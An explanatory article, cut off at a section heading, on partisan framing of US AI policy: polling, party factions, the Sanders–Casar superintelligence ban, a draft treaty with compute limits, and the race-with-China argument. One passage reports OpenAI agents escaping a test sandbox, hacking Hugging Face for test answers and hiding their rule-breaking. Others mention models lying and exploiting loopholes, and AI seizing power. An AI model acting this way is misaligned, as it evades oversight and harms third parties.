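# Partisan framing of AI policy, from calls for a treaty ban to the race with China

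## How a policy issue becomes partisan

Partisan framing of AI policy means presenting questions about artificial intelligence (AI) in terms of political commitments that people held before AI became an issue, such as support for free markets or distrust of international bodies. Partisan conflict over AI is sharpest in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies operate and two parties write nearly all the laws. The practical question is whether any rule for the most capable AI systems can win support from both parties.

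Two announcements a day apart in September 2026 show how sharply American politicians differ on international control of AI. On September 22, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). In the same speech, also covered in Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*, he gave as his reason that the country leads China "by a lot" and that whoever wins AI wins. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that would exceed human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks.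 According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements that stop anyone, anywhere, from building such a system.

### Frames, cues and ownership

A frame presents an issue in a way that selects which problem, cause and remedy the audience considers. Trump frames AI as a race in which the problem is falling behind China, the cause would be domestic rules, and the remedy is to have few of them. Sanders and Casar frame it as a loss of control. A single word can also frame an issue. A week after the UN speech, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the aim as repairing the image of a technology that many Americans blame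 for high electricity prices and lost jobs. The order applies the new name to everything the law already defines as AI, so federal usage gives today's chatbots the same label as the hypothetical systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may use to form their own view. Cues save voters effort, since few have time to study how companies test their AI models. Trump gave a cue at the UN when he said that the people now warning about AI were the same people who had predicted mass death from global warming. A listener who already dismisses the climate warnings can then dismiss the AI warnings without having formed an opinion about AI itself.

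Reputation surveys may show voters following such cues. In 2024 the reputation score of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the difference was 12 points, Axios (2026) reported from its annual Harris ranking of companies. Voters may have been following a president friendly to the industry, who took office between the two surveys, but AI also changed a great deal in that time, and two surveys cannot separate these causes. Supporters also sometimes ignore a cue. In late November 2026 Trump publicly rebuked the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence", and she continued to say "AI" on air the next day, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand*.

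Issue ownership is the public's habit of trusting one party more than the other on a given subject, as Americans have often trusted Democrats more on health care. Neither party owns AI. In an April 2026 Fox News poll (2026), 51% of voters said Democrats would handle it better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans had what Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called a small edge. It was 42% to 40%, again within the margin, according to a Chinese-language news report, 世界新聞網's *紐時民調*. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. Two weeks later, independents sided with the Democrats on AI in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). An Associated Press-NORC poll is more telling because it offered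 "neither" as an answer. About 4 in 10 adults trust neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and only about half of each party's own supporters think their side is better equipped.

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. Polarization is the movement of two parties, or their voters, toward opposing positions. The gap can be smaller than it was years earlier even while the parties are polarizing. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, a gap of 14 points. In June 2026, the figures were 49% and 56%, a gap of 7. Between those surveys, Republican concern peaked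 at 59% in 2023 and then fell, while Democratic concern rose. The two were nearly equal in 2025, at 50% and 51%, and have since begun to diverge, with Democrats now more concerned. Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly moved. A single year of divergence is weak evidence of a lasting trend, though it is in the direction that party cues would predict.

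### Four triggers

AI lawmaking in the United States did not begin as a party fight. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) argues that this is because a new issue has no fixed meaning. From 2019 to 2022, state legislators had no established party cues on AI, no settled coalitions and no obvious committee or policy area for the subject. Whether a bill provoked a partisan reaction therefore depended heavily on its promoters' choices. The paper identifies four triggers for a partisan reaction, each of which can serve as a question to ask about any AI proposal.

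The problem a proposal claims to solve affects whether it becomes partisan. The parties have no old dispute about a problem that AI created, such as automated decisions that nobody can inspect, but when AI only worsens a problem they already fight over, such as racial discrimination, they bring that dispute into the debate. Jacobson and colleagues infer that vagueness can help a first law pass, even if it makes the law harder to carry out.

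Whether an AI policy becomes partisan also depends on the policy tool. Few people object on principle to requiring companies to notify people when they use AI, but a new agency or a strict mandate revives the argument about the size of government. Agreement on mild tools can also be misleading. Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it costs little and implies that using AI is acceptable, while Democrats may accept it because they can't get anything stronger yet, or because they mean to build on it. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus", and it may break down as soon as someone proposes a stronger rule.

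Legislators judge a proposal partly by who speaks for it. Academics can be credible to both parties on narrow questions, while a civil rights group or a technology executive may rally one party and make the other wary. It also matters which existing policy area the proposal falls into. Political scientists call these areas policy subsystems. Policing, insurance and education, for example, each have their own experts, lobbies and customary remedies. Since AI touches all of them, an advocate can look for the area with the friendliest politics, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". It differs from the older idea of venue shopping, which means picking the institution most likely to rule in one's favor.

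The study checked the scheme against a survey of legislators and four state laws, one of which passed unanimously and another on a straight party-line vote. Because all four passed, the study cannot show which trigger defeats a bill. The scheme works better as a set of questions than as a forecast, and the answers often conflict. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses a new problem, a machine that escapes human control. Its tools are about as strong as domestic law offers: a permanent prohibition, a cabinet department and prison terms of up to 20 years. Its sponsors are two leading progressives, but employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. Sanders and Casar liken the bill's penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, a policy area in which both parties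 have long accepted prohibitions. Trump compared AI warnings with climate warnings, which puts the same fear in a policy area where the parties lack that agreement.

### Earlier alignments and present factions

Political divisions over technology have shifted before in the United States. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, divide the years from 1994 to 2024 into phases. At first, both "new Democrats" and free-market conservatives saw internet companies as the pride of the economy. The usual left-right division followed, as the left sought privacy rules and net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic by network operators) and the right defended free enterprise. Then populists in both parties turned against the largest companies, producing pairs such as the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Josh Hawley on antitrust, and the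 Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn on children's online safety. For AI, Mehlman and Perault expected a fourth division, between people who trust government to write good rules and people who think rules will protect big companies from competition. They noted that a British parliamentary report had cited two usual opponents, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, for the same warning that incumbents could capture the regulators.

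That warning is now common on the tech right, the investors, founders and officials on the American right who want fast AI development and few rules. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argues that if OpenAI and its rival Anthropic think progress is too fast, they can slow down without asking Washington to restrain their competitors. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that Trump's allies in venture capital see the companies' safety alarms as a ploy to get favorable regulation. The populist right also distrusts large technology companies but concludes that government should limit AI. Hawley, a member of this group, has opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk". A third Republican group, the national-security hawks, judges AI policy mainly by its effect on the rivalry with China. Hawks often side with the tech right on domestic rules, but many want tight controls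 on advanced chip exports, which chipmakers and some investors resist.

Democrats divide differently. Progressives such as Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, think AI is dangerous and concentrates wealth in a few firms. Organized labor cares most about jobs and about employers' use of software to monitor and manage staff. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while Republican opinion barely changed. Business-friendly Democrats want safeguards that do not drive companies away. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, home to much of the industry, vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024. Many Democrats fit none of these groups neatly. Senator Ruben Gallego has asked for a select committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wants OpenAI to open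 its models to federal safety reviews. Both proposals are conventional and fall well short of a ban. Basu describes a party that, in September 2026, agreed the matter was urgent but had no common plan.

### What "bipartisan" can mean

Bipartisan support can come from voters, from a bill's sponsors, or from the legislators who vote on it. Among voters it is common. About 8 in 10 adults told Associated Press-NORC pollsters that keeping AI under human control is highly important, including most Democrats and most Republicans. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) found that more Republicans supported AI regulation than opposed it, even when the question warned that stricter rules could cede the lead to China. Joint sponsorship is rarer, but Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune are working on a plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. In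 September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, but urging action is a weaker commitment than sponsoring a bill.

Congress can fail to pass AI legislation even when voters agree, for several reasons. Polls usually measure support for a goal, but legislators must also agree on how to reach it, and a Republican who wants AI under human control may still reject a new federal department. Voters also have different priorities. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm. Party leaders also largely decide what reaches a vote. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that he would call members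 back to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but warned against rules that Congress did not yet understand.

Voting rules make it even harder to pass a bill. A simple majority is enough in the House, but most bills in the Senate need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the final vote, with exceptions for certain budget measures. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. No party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s. Basu judged agreement on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable in 2026, and probably until Trump's term ends in early 2029, whichever party controls Congress. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban in January 2027, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares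 AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported.

A treaty ban is an international agreement that forbids building superintelligence and provides checks on compliance. If submitted as a treaty, it would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the House would have no vote. Presidents have also made international agreements, such as trade deals, that both chambers approve as ordinary legislation. Either way, a president has to negotiate the agreement and be willing to bring it into force. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law, it could make a worldwide ban the declared aim of American policy, but the ban itself would still require an international agreement.

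## The call to ban superintelligence by law or treaty

The demand to ban superintelligence grew out of an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, published in March 2023. The letter asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If the labs refused, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Three years later, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quoted those words in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* to support that bill. The labs kept training after the letter, and Musk soon founded an AI company of his own. In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a draft text for a worldwide moratorium, which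 borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reproduces the statement in full. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The statement is a single sentence and does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how.

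A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a complete draft of a treaty ban, with limits, inspections and sanctions, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Sanders–Casar bill brought the demand for a ban to Congress in September 2026. The 2025 statement and the draft treaty would both lift the ban once superintelligence could be built safely. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and end only the pause on other advanced AI.

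### The argument and its weak points

Scher and colleagues make the fullest case for a treaty. They argue that superintelligence could escape human control, that nobody has a reliable way to control it, that one country's restraint would fail if others kept developing it, and that governments could verify compliance with an agreement to stop. A reader who rejects any of these claims has a reason to reject the treaty.

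Most dangers of advanced AI, such as mass unemployment or help with biological weapons, come from its use as a tool, and Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive them. They worry more about a system that pursues its own goals and is capable enough to take power from people permanently. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

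Sanders and Casar instead base their argument on recent events. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

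Skeptics see such stories as advertising. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) argues that a company that warns its product could end civilization is also telling customers how powerful the product is. The column describes today's AI as a tool without desires or an instinct for self-preservation. But marketing is a poor explanation for a hack that damaged OpenAI's reputation for competence. It also doesn't explain why employees of AI companies have endorsed a bill that could send their bosses to prison. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes one of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, as saying that "we shouldn't be playing such games". And a system doesn't need desires to be hard to control, since OpenAI's agents were only trying to finish an assignment. The incident is weaker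 evidence about superintelligence itself, because the agents were after test answers rather than power, and OpenAI eventually found out what they had done.

The claim that nobody can reliably control such a system rests on how companies build AI. An automated training process shapes a model's behavior by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers inside it, and researchers can interpret only fragments of the result. When a model misbehaves, engineers cannot find and fix a faulty line of code. Developers also still fail at easier problems. Users can trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite efforts to prevent it.

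AI might help solve this problem, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Anthropic has made automated safety research a priority, and OpenAI once had a team devoted to it. Scher and colleagues accept that this approach might work if companies became far more cautious. But a model strong enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. The disagreement is then about how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues would not accept even a 10% chance of extinction, and point out that the nuclear industry must guard against risks hundreds of times less likely.

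Another objection is that existing law is enough. Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that if an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, prosecutors can enforce the laws against those crimes. That works for the harms AI has done so far, but it offers little protection against a permanent loss of human control, which no court could undo.

The argument about restraint depends on how close the competitors are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Companies face the same problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would favor slowing down if others did the same. A country with a large enough lead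 could stop alone for a while, and Trump describes the American lead as large. But Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades, which is longer than any plausible lead.

Many opponents of regulation accept this part of the argument but draw the opposite conclusion. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the United States could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). This is the race argument, that regulating AI at home would let China or another rival take the lead. A treaty is meant to prevent this by stopping everyone at once.

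It would therefore need a way to catch cheats. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and few factories can make them, so Scher and colleagues propose to locate the chips and monitor what their owners do with them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (the individual calculations a computer performs) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so companies could go on running such models but could not train new ones on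 that scale. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls and perhaps sanctions, and members could disrupt any project that came near superintelligence.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold annually. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a 10²⁴ run with 10²² operations, the level below which the draft requires no approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban the research that produces such improvements, and check on researchers through interviews and whistleblower programs, though they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm in private, whereas chips are expensive and physical.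 Scher and colleagues are reassured that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills, but AI models now do a growing part of this work.

Raus doubts that China would obey such rules at all. Under the draft, the United States could use its own intelligence agencies as well as inspectors to check compliance, so it would not have to rely on Chinese good faith. But both governments would have to want an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in 2025. Trump wrote in September 2026 that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX", so the American side had not grown more worried by then.

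### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill reached Congress. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version they introduced on September 23, announced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The change partly addresses the Townhall column's warning that the earlier version could cover the software in ordinary smartphones. It does not address Raus's objection that science has no agreed test for superintelligence. A court would have to decide what counts as a domain and how many make up "most",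 and nobody can safely test whether a machine could overthrow a government.

The bill would also ban AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says they include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

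The pause on advanced AI uses a different test. In the House version, it generally applies to systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, so a president who was slow to fill the posts could prolong it.

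After the pause, the department would license advanced AI. Developers would submit plans for approval before building a system and would need approval again before releasing it to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, the department could order companies to take a dangerous system off the internet, change it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. By contrast, a Trump administration executive order has ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

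The 20-year maximum prison term would apply even to people who break certain provisions recklessly. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent because it generally means ignoring a known, serious risk. The bill would also bar some offenders from the AI industry for 10 years. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and the government could force them to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

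The bill would not bind China, because a domestic statute governs people and companies under American jurisdiction, while a treaty binds the governments that join it. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements, but the American ban and pause would take effect even if no other country agreed. By Scher and colleagues' own estimate, such a unilateral halt might gain six months. On the day the bill was introduced, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk, which is an argument against self-regulation but does not address China. Supporters could add that a country that has already stopped can more credibly ask others to stop, though it would also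 have given up something to bargain with.

Reason argues instead that the precursor clause would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors' announcement says that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. Reason accepts that people could argue about whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

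Casar has come closest to saying whether the bill would apply to existing systems. He told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but also that it would immediately halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans. He therefore seems to want it to cover some existing systems. Because the department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, a company might be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden one. That could be difficult, because AI research consists largely of writing and testing software, which many companies buy AI to do.

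Casar has since proposed what he calls a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks it might win some Republican support. Its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, because the original bill uses the term once without defining it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the original bill, still wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda.

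### Why the ban appeals to the left and to parts of the right

Sanders wanted to limit the power of large companies long before he took up superintelligence, and the ban fits that record. In late 2025 he told CNN that Musk and other technology billionaires were not staying up at night worrying about working people (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). He has also called for breaking up OpenAI, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Casar has complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". International cooperation is another familiar cause on the left. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement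 with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be much weaker than a ban.

These commitments bring in supporters who may care little about extinction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes AI safety as a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because labor and environmental groups have more members and more lobbyists. Its example is the bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026 to halt construction of data centers until Congress passed laws on safety, electricity prices and the sharing of AI's profits. The bill contained no plan for a treaty. Sanders spoke at length about the risk of extinction when he announced it, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. Unions might settle for job protections and environmental groups for fewer data centers, which would leave the treaty with fewer supporters.

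On the right, some of the support comes from religion. Christians who believe that God made humans in his own image may object to a machine built to surpass people at everything, even if it never harms anyone. The 2025 statement appeals to such views by listing the loss of human dignity among its concerns, according to CyberScoop. Sanders sometimes uses similar language. He has said that teenagers who treat chatbots as friends raise questions about "what it means to be human".

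Distrust of technology companies can also lead conservatives to fear AI. Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* is by a free-market conservative who shares almost all of Sanders' fears about AI, though he has campaigned against him on health care and climate policy. He traces his alarm to years of fighting what he calls censorship by large technology firms. But he expects to disagree with Sanders about solutions, and worries that heavy regulation would halt innovation or build one side's politics into AI.

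### The signers and the Pro-Human Assembly

People from across the political spectrum signed the 2025 statement. They include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who led the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, also signed, along with Prince Harry, Meghan Markle and five Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.) Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI, lent the statement technical authority. The signatories endorsed a prohibition in principle, without having to choose between a treaty and a domestic law or agree to inspections or a new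 department. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Mullen can make the idea respectable to different audiences, but none of them has a vote in Congress.

Eleven months later, on September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought some of the same camps together in person at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The institute had issued 33 principles in March, among them that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies must answer for its effects. Nearly 300 people attended, including clergy from several denominations and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Bannon spoke directly after Sanders.

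Sanders and Bannon both attacked AI executives. Sanders objected to their money in elections, and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both wanted tougher rules at home, but they disagreed on China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic regulation. He wanted no chips for China and no Chinese citizens in American labs. He also told the audience that "we're not doomers", so it is unclear how far he shares Sanders' fear of losing control of AI.

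The two therefore share an opponent and a general wish for rules, but not a remedy. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would put the United States and China on the same executive council and have them accept each other's checks. Bannon wants to cut the contact that such a treaty depends on. Their positions overlap most on export controls, which the Sanders–Casar bill would use against foreign superintelligence projects and the draft treaty would use against countries that stay outside it. But the draft treats China as a founding member, whereas Bannon's controls are aimed at China. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. She is a progressive Democrat, so her support did not broaden the coalition.

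### What keeps conservatives from a treaty

Many conservatives object to international bodies that limit what the United States may do, whatever the subject. Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" appeals to this concern for national sovereignty. Scher and colleagues try to reassure such critics by giving the United States a seat on the executive council and leaving each country free to check compliance for itself. They would still let foreign inspectors into American data centers, and they admit that inspections could expose sensitive information. They also accept that their draft would end the American lead in AI, which a nationalist may consider reason enough to reject it.

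Support for small government is a separate obstacle, even to a purely domestic ban. A column in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that AI able to evade human control would be a danger unlike almost any other that governments have faced. It still opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, because a cabinet department would decide which AI systems may exist. It cites losses of $9 billion at the Postal Service in 2025 and nearly $600 million at Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, but concedes that these do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its greater objection is that politicians would use the department against their opponents.

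Scher and colleagues take a similar fear seriously, since their treaty would have governments track chips and researchers. They reply that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument should trouble a conservative who distrusts technology executives. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, and who would therefore see new government powers as the treaty's only certain effect.

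Some Republicans have backed milder measures that avoid both objections. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would have the existing Department of Energy run a program to evaluate advanced AI. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

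At least one advocate finds a deal with China easier to support than the domestic ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called in the conservative *Washington Examiner* for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. Three weeks later he praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their bill, saying the problem needed "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

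## The argument that regulation would lose the race with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that China would overtake America if America paused. He was repeating an argument that Republicans had made in detail the year before. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made it in his opening statement at a hearing on May 8, 2025, which the committee published as *Winning the AI Race* (2025). That July, the Trump administration made it official policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

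### The case for speed

Cruz told the hearing that the country that leads in AI will shape the global order of the 21st century. Afterward he said the winner would dominate "both economically and militarily", according to *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. He cited the history of the internet as evidence for light regulation. Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and temporarily blocked new internet taxes in 1998, while Europe regulated heavily. The two economies were about the same size in 1993, but by 2025 the American one was more than 50% larger. Cruz credited technology and shale energy with virtually all the difference.

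He therefore opposed licensing, audits and even government guidance on best practices, which he called "a wolf in sheep's clothing". Jacobson and colleagues had found that mild policy tools seldom start a partisan fight. The race argument can start one over them anyway, because it implies that any friction, however small, helps China.

Following the same reasoning, the Action Plan directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

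A stronger version of the argument accepts that AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that AI could gravely threaten national security within two to three years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. On this view, a democracy should build the most powerful systems first and then write the rules from a position of strength. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University and the most thorough critic of this approach, sums it up as "win first, tidy up later" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

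Democrats also talk about a race. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat at Cruz's hearing, said she was "all for winning", but wanted to win through research funding, chip factories, electricity and federal technical standards. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the government to adopt AI faster than its rivals. He argued that clear safeguards would help, because officials hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

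These Democrats accept the rivalry but not Cruz's conclusion. To reach that conclusion from the rivalry, a race proponent must also show that a lead in AI lasts, that China is close and will not stop, that American rules significantly slow American developers, and that the lost speed does more harm than the rules prevent.

### Does a lead last?

The size of the American lead over China in AI depends on how one measures it. Abiri relies mainly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. On that site, the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. MeriTalk, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that it was 2.7% in March 2026, after the two countries had traded the lead several times.

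Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a steadier American advantage. On its index of overall capability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. Arena probably understates the gap, since a weaker model can answer an everyday question as well as a stronger one.

By both measures, no single achievement stays exclusive for long. Abiri explains that this is because researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. But the United States has kept its lead by producing new advances as China copied the old ones.

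Anthropic thinks the American lead could grow. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that Chinese labs stay close by exploiting gaps in American chip controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the American lead at about 6.5 months and calculated that it would be about 13 without distillation. Both estimates support the claim that a lead can last, but extending it this way requires regulating what American companies sell and whom they serve.

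Even a short lead could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself, because the leader's advantage would then compound. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this argument, and it is the best reason to care about a lead of a few months. But self-improvement also makes haste more dangerous, because AI that rapidly improves itself would be the hardest kind to control.

### Is China close, and would it stop?

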